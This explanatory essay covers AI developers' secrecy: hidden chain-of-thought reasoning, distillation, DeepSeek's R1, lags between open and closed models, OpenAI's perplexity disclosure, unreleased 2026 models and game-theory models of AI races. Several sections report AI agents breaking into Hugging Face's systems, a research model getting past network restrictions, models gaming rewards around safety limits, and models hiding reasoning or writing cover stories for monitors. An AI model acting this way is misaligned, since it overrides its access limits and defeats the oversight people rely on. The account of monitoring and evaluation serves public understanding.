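Monitoring means reading the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. If OpenAI trained the model to keep its reasoning polite and within the rules, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving badly. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the chain of thought this way, and it did not want customers to see the unpolished result.

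This is a better safety argument than the one for GPT-4, because it explains how displaying the text could make the model less safe. But it mainly justifies hiding the text from ordinary customers. OpenAI could have shown it to outside researchers without training the model to please those researchers. DeepSeek let users read its model's reasoning, so showing it publicly was also possible, though DeepSeek may have cared less about monitoring. Competitive advantage explains the policy more completely, since any customer could be collecting the text for a rival.

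### What distillation can copy

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. The copier sends the first model many questions, saves the replies, and trains its own model to produce the same text. This requires an account but no access to the first model's weights. Companies also distill their own models to make cheaper versions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used R1, its reasoning model, to train several smaller models, which then reasoned better than before.

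Hiding the chain of thought withholds the most useful material for training a copy. A model trained on the full solution to the train problem can learn to split up a journey time, but if it sees only "4:15", it learns little it can apply to other train problems. A summary helps the copy somewhat, but may leave out the false starts and corrections that would teach it to catch its own mistakes.

A developer can also teach reasoning without any examples to copy. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. Its researchers collected problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check, and had the model attempt each problem 16 times. They rewarded correct answers, along with a required layout, and did not judge the reasoning. They compared each attempt's reward, r, with the others for the same problem:

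A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the correct attempts and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

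Over 10,400 rounds of this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, slightly above OpenAI's figure for o1. Each company ran its own tests, so the small difference means little. R1-Zero also began writing longer solutions and rechecking its work. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1's reasoning easier to read, the researchers trained it on thousands of readable examples before its reinforcement learning.

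OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text generated by other companies' AI. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models.

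R1-Zero's results are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need o1's hidden reasoning, at least for problems with checkable answers. But DeepSeek's models may still have learned something from OpenAI's. The underlying model could solve some AIME problems before the reinforcement learning began, and it may have picked up part of that ability from AI-written text. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the evidence is in account records and training data that the developers keep secret.

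### How long the secrets protected OpenAI

The time it took others to match OpenAI's models varied a good deal.

| OpenAI's model | Announced | What others did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | More than five groups replicated it | Within 6 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Meta released Llama 3 405B, an open model of similar ability | More than a year |
| o1-preview, the early version of o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek released R1 | About 4 months |

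The last two comparisons come from *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a machine-learning test. It describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though R1 did not fully catch up. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, much less than the year or so that rivals in Levin's survey typically needed to copy a new product.

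OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and worked better with more compute, made it much less risky for competitors to invest in the same approach. But DeepSeek was probably heading that way already. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, its researchers had published the training algorithm they later used for R1-Zero.

Meta matched GPT-4 even though OpenAI had not published the model's size or training method. A company can therefore keep such details secret long after doing so has stopped protecting it from competitors. Outsiders can also estimate some of what a company hides. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and rates this figure "likely". It rates its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative".

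Epoch also measures how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. It combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and looks at how long ago closed models reached the open models' current level. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.

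The estimate is rough. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap Epoch is measuring. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months overall and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity. Epoch counts from a model's release, so the lag behind companies' internal models is longer.

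Four months is a short lead, but closed developers can renew it by releasing a better model every few months. They then always have something they can charge for that open models cannot yet match. They need to keep each method secret only until the next one is ready. Some of the lead may come from having more computers, and that part would remain even if every method were public.

### Why DeepSeek gave its model away

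DeepSeek published R1's weights as well as its method. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained the policy to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He argued that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not use it to stop others from catching up. He believed that a company's lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning, and that publishing attracts good engineers because they are proud when others build on their work.

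The argument suits a challenger well. DeepSeek was little known outside China, so giving its model away put few foreign customers at risk and could win it a lot of attention. Epoch found that R1 rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’* reported that within days DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Free weights also put pressure on the prices of companies that depend on selling access. DeepSeek avoided Google's mistake with MapReduce by releasing a working model as well as papers.

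Publishing R1 helps DeepSeek's competitors. Any company with enough chips can run the model and sell access to it without paying DeepSeek, and OpenAI's engineers can read the paper. A developer may therefore publish less once it has customers to protect. Alibaba has published the weights of some Qwen models, but Epoch lists others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through Alibaba's paid service.

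DeepSeek's success made OpenAI reconsider how open it should be. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. That August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, two days before it launched GPT-5. Epoch scores the open model at 141 and GPT-5 at 150, so OpenAI published a model it was about to surpass, as Google had done with its first AI chip.

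### Pachocki's essay on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a measure closer to its current work, showing how its models had improved in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that companies usually guard such figures closely as trade secrets.

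A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki reported the logarithm of perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in the models' training data. If he used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, readers can convert each figure into the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token.

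| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki argues that large new abilities came with these seemingly small improvements, though he admits that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. The figures also leave out much of what makes a model useful. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's answers without lowering its perplexity.

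The essay's graph gave competitors some useful information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come mostly from later stages of training, including the work on reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement sped up sharply in 2026. The graph also includes an internal model that is better than any released one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI itself.

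He still withheld everything a competitor would need to reproduce the improvement: the size of the models, the computing power used to train them, the training data and the methods. He gave GPT-4's score but none of the details that OpenAI had left out of its 2023 report. The test is also secret, because it consists of OpenAI's code.

Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. That reason is plausible, though a company that is ahead may also benefit from showing it. By the logic of unravelling, when one company publishes a good score, people may suspect that companies that stay silent have worse ones. Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, which it said was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's silence is harder to interpret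 because, as thezvi explained, it had recently sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive "quiet period" until 14 December, so it might have kept quiet whatever its score.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measures, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. His example of such progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the technique OpenAI cited when it hid o1's reasoning. He warns that AI could produce a burst of pretraining improvements as soon as 2027, and that safety research would be unlikely to keep up.

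OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry AI limits tied to perplexity but did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it.

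Comparing companies would also be difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "function" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25 percent, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 50 percent. Both give the whole word a 25 percent chance, but the second model's log-perplexity is half as large. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

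Companies would also have to take the same test. Microsoft could do so only because it uses OpenAI's method of dividing text and had access to OpenAI's private code. Other developers would need a new test that all of them could take, and someone outside the companies would probably have to keep it secret so that no developer could train on it.

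## Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The internal model on Pachocki's graph was one of several that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2026 without releasing them. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's strongest model through a leak, a month after employees started using it. They learned of some of OpenAI's models because those models broke into another company's systems. By November, employees at both companies were telling Axios that their best models might be too dangerous to release at all.

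### Why employees get the best model first

Employees can start using a new model as soon as it is good enough to help them, but customers have to wait until the company has tested it, built filters against misuse and set aside enough chips to serve them. Internal use is also part of the testing, because employees who use a model for real work find faults that prepared tests miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses problems in Anthropic's own safety procedures that the company found after employees had used the model.

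A model that writes software and runs experiments helps build the next one, so a developer loses time by leaving the model idle until launch. Some models never reach customers. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its employees began using it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the company announced Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, nine weeks later. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 17 weeks, a hypothetical interval, and follows the same schedule, announcing each model after six weeks of internal use and selling it after 15. Its employees would have a model that outsiders had not heard of about a third of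 the time, and one that outsiders could not use 88 percent of the time.

A six-week head start of this kind would raise Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models from four months to about five and a half.

### When outsiders found out

| Model | Internal use or event | Public learned | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February | 26 March | Press report of a leaked draft | 30 days |
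| OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 16 July (the attack, but not who was behind it) | The victim's disclosure | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Heavy internal use, apparently by 15 July | 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | Probably at least 30 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September | September | OpenAI's announcement of a result | Unknown |
| OpenAI research model that got past network restrictions | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI's incident report | 5 days or less |

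News of the incidents came out fastest. A victim has its own reasons to disclose an attack, so the developer cannot choose the date. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, the company did not work out until four days later that its own agents had probably done it. Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

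ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face case, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. It also reports that California sued OpenAI in November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but if the count is right, the table includes only a small sample of the incidents.

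OpenAI revealed its unreleased mathematics model by publishing the model's results. In September the company claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a research version of Claude that the company had not released. Mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. Competitors can judge from the proof how good the model is, but they can learn almost nothing from it about how to train a similar one.

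These delays are much shorter than those at Google, which used its data-centre systems for a year or more before describing them. But a six-week delay matters more for a language model than for a file system, because models improve so quickly that six weeks is a large part of the time one stays the best available.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic could tell during training that Mythos Preview was likely to be unusually capable. It worried that the model might damage the company's computer systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely. The first early version passed, and employees began using it on 24 February.

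Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders need this skill to repair software, but attackers can use it to break in.

The public learned of the model before Anthropic announced it. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that it had found a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring its publishing system. The draft described a new tier of models, larger and more intelligent than Opus, which had been the company's best. Since Anthropic had already drafted the post, it evidently meant to announce the model anyway, and the leak brought the news forward by only 12 days.

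On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave more than 40 organisations, including some that maintain widely used software, access for cybersecurity only, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In the system card, Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, had not required it to withhold this one. This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model that most people could not buy.

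In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that other developers would release models with capabilities similar to Mythos's in six to 18 months. Axios had already learned that OpenAI and others were working on such models. On 1 September, just under five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said that its model Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill. The two companies use different tests, so Astra may not have matched Mythos in every respect, but Graham's lower estimate of six months looks about right. Rivals already building such models could learn little from the announcement except how far Anthropic had got.

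In June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, which let it sell the technology while restricting its most dangerous uses. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it announced a broad release of Astra but limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

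Selective access lets a company earn money from most of a model's abilities without giving everyone the rest. It also lets the company choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios called this a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where an advantage had previously come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that Anthropic's reasons matter less than the fact that a private company makes the decision, though it concedes that forcing a company to sell to its competitors would also have drawbacks.

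### Secret models and withheld models

A developer can hide a model's existence, or it can announce the model and withhold access. Only hiding its existence allows a full competitive surprise, because an announcement shows rivals that such a model is possible, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. But rivals cannot test or distil a model without access to it. Withholding access therefore protects both the company from copying and the public from misuse, which makes the company's motive as hard to determine as it was with GPT-4.

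Anthropic kept Model 2 secret until August, when it disclosed the model in a report but did not release it. The company described Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Employees were using both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, generating data, and long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. The report also covered Model 1, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes as broadly similar to the Mythos models and not expected to be widely used even inside the company.

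Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* concluded that Anthropic thought Model 2 too powerful to release, but Anthropic told Axios that it was one of the exploratory versions the company never meant to sell. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since Model 2 was only somewhat better than Mythos 5 and preparing any model for customers takes a lot of work. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's engineers had a better model than any of its customers had, and some of those customers compete with Anthropic.

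Xataka also reports that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2, because it had no plans to release it. This is a weakness in the company's approach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes it a central claim that models acting against their developer's intentions are more likely to cause a catastrophe when used inside Anthropic than when used by customers. If so, a model that employees use heavily needs testing for such behaviour at least as much as one on sale. Anthropic did review Model 2 before approving it for internal use, and found its behaviour no worse than that of Mythos 5.

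### Signs of a safety motive

Whether a company restricts its own employees' use of a model is better evidence of its motives than whether it refuses to sell the model. A developer has no competitive reason to limit its own use of a good model, but it has a strong reason to do so if it fears what the model might do. By this test, Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of such fear, since it took only a day. The pauses later in the year are stronger evidence because they disrupted more work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them got past restrictions on its network access, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

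OpenAI has said that this pause hurt it competitively and that it acted without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. Anthropic said that no particular incident prompted the delay.

Caution can also be good for business. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to go public. They had to convince investors that they were growing quickly, and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. An 11-day pause might reassure governments more than it worries investors.

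OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. In August OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model was "Critical". That month Anthropic said its own models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

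Governments can also delay a release. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the administration had raised security concerns about GPT-5.6. Companies were unsure at the time how much the government wanted to review new models before public release.

Withholding a model for safety reasons can still speed up a rival. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and, by its own account, kept it from the public to do safety research. OpenAI had been considering launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports, citing four people, that Sam Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project in mid-November 2022 and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month. If this account is right, ChatGPT, which surprised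 Google, was partly a response to a model Anthropic had not released, and OpenAI had not learned from the rumours that Anthropic was in no hurry to release it.

### The Axios report of 24 November

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills for her report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control. Some employees thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

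Two technical problems worried them. The first is that in reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards in ways their developers did not intend, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that chain-of-thought monitoring may not catch this. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. This undermines the monitoring that OpenAI had wanted to protect when it hid o1's reasoning from customers.

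The companies and outside researchers were therefore debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. A less drastic option was to offer the models' abilities through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians, which would help with particular kinds of work without giving customers open-ended access to the model. According to unwire.hk, neither company had formally decided to stop public releases.

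Two dozen sources is a lot for a report based on anonymous sources, and the companies did not dispute in their replies to Axios that the debate was taking place. But readers cannot tell how many of the sources worked at each company, how senior they were or which models they had seen. Frightened employees are also more likely than others to call a reporter. The claim that the models were hard to control has the best support, because OpenAI had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack and the September incident. The claim that models write cover stories for their monitors relies more heavily on the unnamed sources.

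An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Criminals can't misuse an internal model unless they steal it, but employees may connect it to the company's code and computers, where its own mistakes could do serious damage. Business Today reported that researchers also warned that even testing such systems internally was risky.

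Democratic politicians reacted within hours. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wanted the public to "hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Before regular trading opened that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time, but only the date connects the fall to the article.

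### What Anthropic publishes about internal use

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, so outsiders could not learn about a model it never released from system cards alone. In February 2026 the company issued its first risk report, and it expects to publish one every three to six months whether or not it has a new model to release. The second report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, with sections on unreleased models, the review a model must pass before employees can use it, and how the company monitors that use.

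Anthropic disclosed some information that outsiders could not have discovered by testing its products. Besides Model 2, it disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its filters against biological weapons were off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. It also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions from "very low" to "low".

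According to the August report, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to a Benzinga article carried by Webull. Doubling the pace matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research in April was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. The company revised this threshold in August.

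The claims about code and pace are easy to reconcile. Suppose programming takes 40 percent of a research team's time and AI makes it three times as fast. Programming then takes 13 percent of the original time and other work still takes 60 percent, so the project takes 73 percent as long and moves about 1.4 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would move only 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up other work, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results.

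A month later Anthropic published a figure closer to that other work. According to Reuters, the company said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a project does not necessarily mean that a model could have finished it alone. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic still rated the model well below its human researchers and engineers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reached consistent findings.

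Anthropic has become less sure of such judgements. Its models already do so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer measure improvements. A company can therefore publish a good deal about its internal models without knowing how capable they are.

### What OpenAI publishes, and whom it lets in

OpenAI set out its rules for internal models in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The rules cover research, internal deployment and public release separately, and OpenAI expects them to slow its releases. During research, the company keeps its most advanced models in restricted environments with no connection to the live internet. The Hugging Face attack had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, so OpenAI also monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*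 (2026).

Once OpenAI approves a model for internal deployment, employees can give it wider access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and computer systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the greater risk at this stage and relies more on the model's own training and real-time monitoring. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

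The new rules also call for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply long before a release, when outsiders may not know that the model exists. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make its own documents as rigorous as those in aviation.

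If only OpenAI reads a safety case, outsiders still have to trust the company. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will examine its models from inside. Apollo will look at some unreleased models and judge whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

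The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

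Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

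## Whether knowing about rivals makes an AI race more dangerous

When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining scores, he gave competitors a better idea of how far ahead the company was. It is not obvious whether this kind of information makes an AI race safer. Rivals may cut safety work to get ahead if they learn that they are close, or relax if they learn that they are far apart. Without any information, they have to guess and may guess badly. Economists and political scientists have built simple mathematical models of such races. These models use invented numbers, but they help to show when secrecy reduces the danger and when it adds to it.

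### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

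Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so if µ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice as much.

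Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They compared three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's.

When two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose complete safety if they know nothing. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 5 percentage points more often. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would now carry a 10 percent risk of disaster, which cancels the gain.

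If each team knows its own capability c, it sets its safety at c/2. A strong team expects to win and doesn't want to spoil its victory, while a weak team seldom wins, so it has less to lose and more reason to take risks.

If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses the highest safety at which its rival gains nothing by undercutting it. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2 and the rival's is 0.9. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, its score would be 0.6, and the rival could win with a safety just under 0.3. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3. The rival could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

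| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0.9 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Making capabilities public reduces the risk when the teams are far apart and increases it when they are close, and on average it increases the risk in this model. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, but when all capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. Both risks fall as skill becomes more important (higher µ), but the risk with private knowledge falls much closer to zero. At µ = 10, the average risk is about 1 percent with private knowledge and 10 percent with public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of harm from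 true information an information hazard.

Lower enmity can reverse the result. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if all teams' capabilities are public. A team that can tolerate its rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it, so the leader can be somewhat cautious even when its known lead is small. But if µ rises to 2, private knowledge is again slightly safer, with a risk of 19 percent compared with 23 percent when capabilities are public.

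The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60 percent if no team knows anything and about 67 percent in the other two conditions.

AI developers test their own models constantly, so total ignorance no longer describes them well. They can only choose how much to tell each other. An enmity of 1, which makes losing the race as bad as a catastrophe, also seems too high for companies, because losing a market is much better than being caught in a catastrophe. The model therefore supports secrecy among them less strongly than its best-known result suggests.

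### One race, one winner

The 2013 model has a single race with a single winner, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and several make money at once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which teams that ignore safety save money and move faster. A team that follows the rules half the time runs half the risk of disaster, and a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. That fits a lawsuit or a scandal better than a catastrophe that harms everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two safe teams finish together and split the prize, so a careful team doesn't necessarily lose everything.

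The assumption that safety always slows development is also doubtful. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a page on the web forum LessWrong, argued that developers may need some safety for their systems to work at all. Carelessness can also waste time, as OpenAI found when it had to stop training its best models for 11 days in September 2026. If some precautions speed a team up, competition will encourage them. The model then applies only to precautions that slow a team down, such as months of extra testing before a launch.

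### When luck matters

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states developing a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, a 73 percent chance when m is 5 and a 98 percent chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

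In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer when m was below that. Cutting corners in a close race makes sense only if a tiny advantage will decide it. As m falls and luck matters more, two states that can see they are evenly matched soon stop doing so. States that know only their own capability become careful more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks they would avoid if they knew how far behind they were.

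Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready, and were working in secret and cutting corners on safety. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have had much the same effect whatever the value of m.

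It is hard to say which side of the threshold AI companies are on. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's error from far smaller models, which suggests that more money and chips reliably produce progress. But companies have been much worse at predicting which abilities will appear or which products people will want. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that m is difficult to measure, and there is no reason to expect the threshold of 6 to hold outside their simulation.

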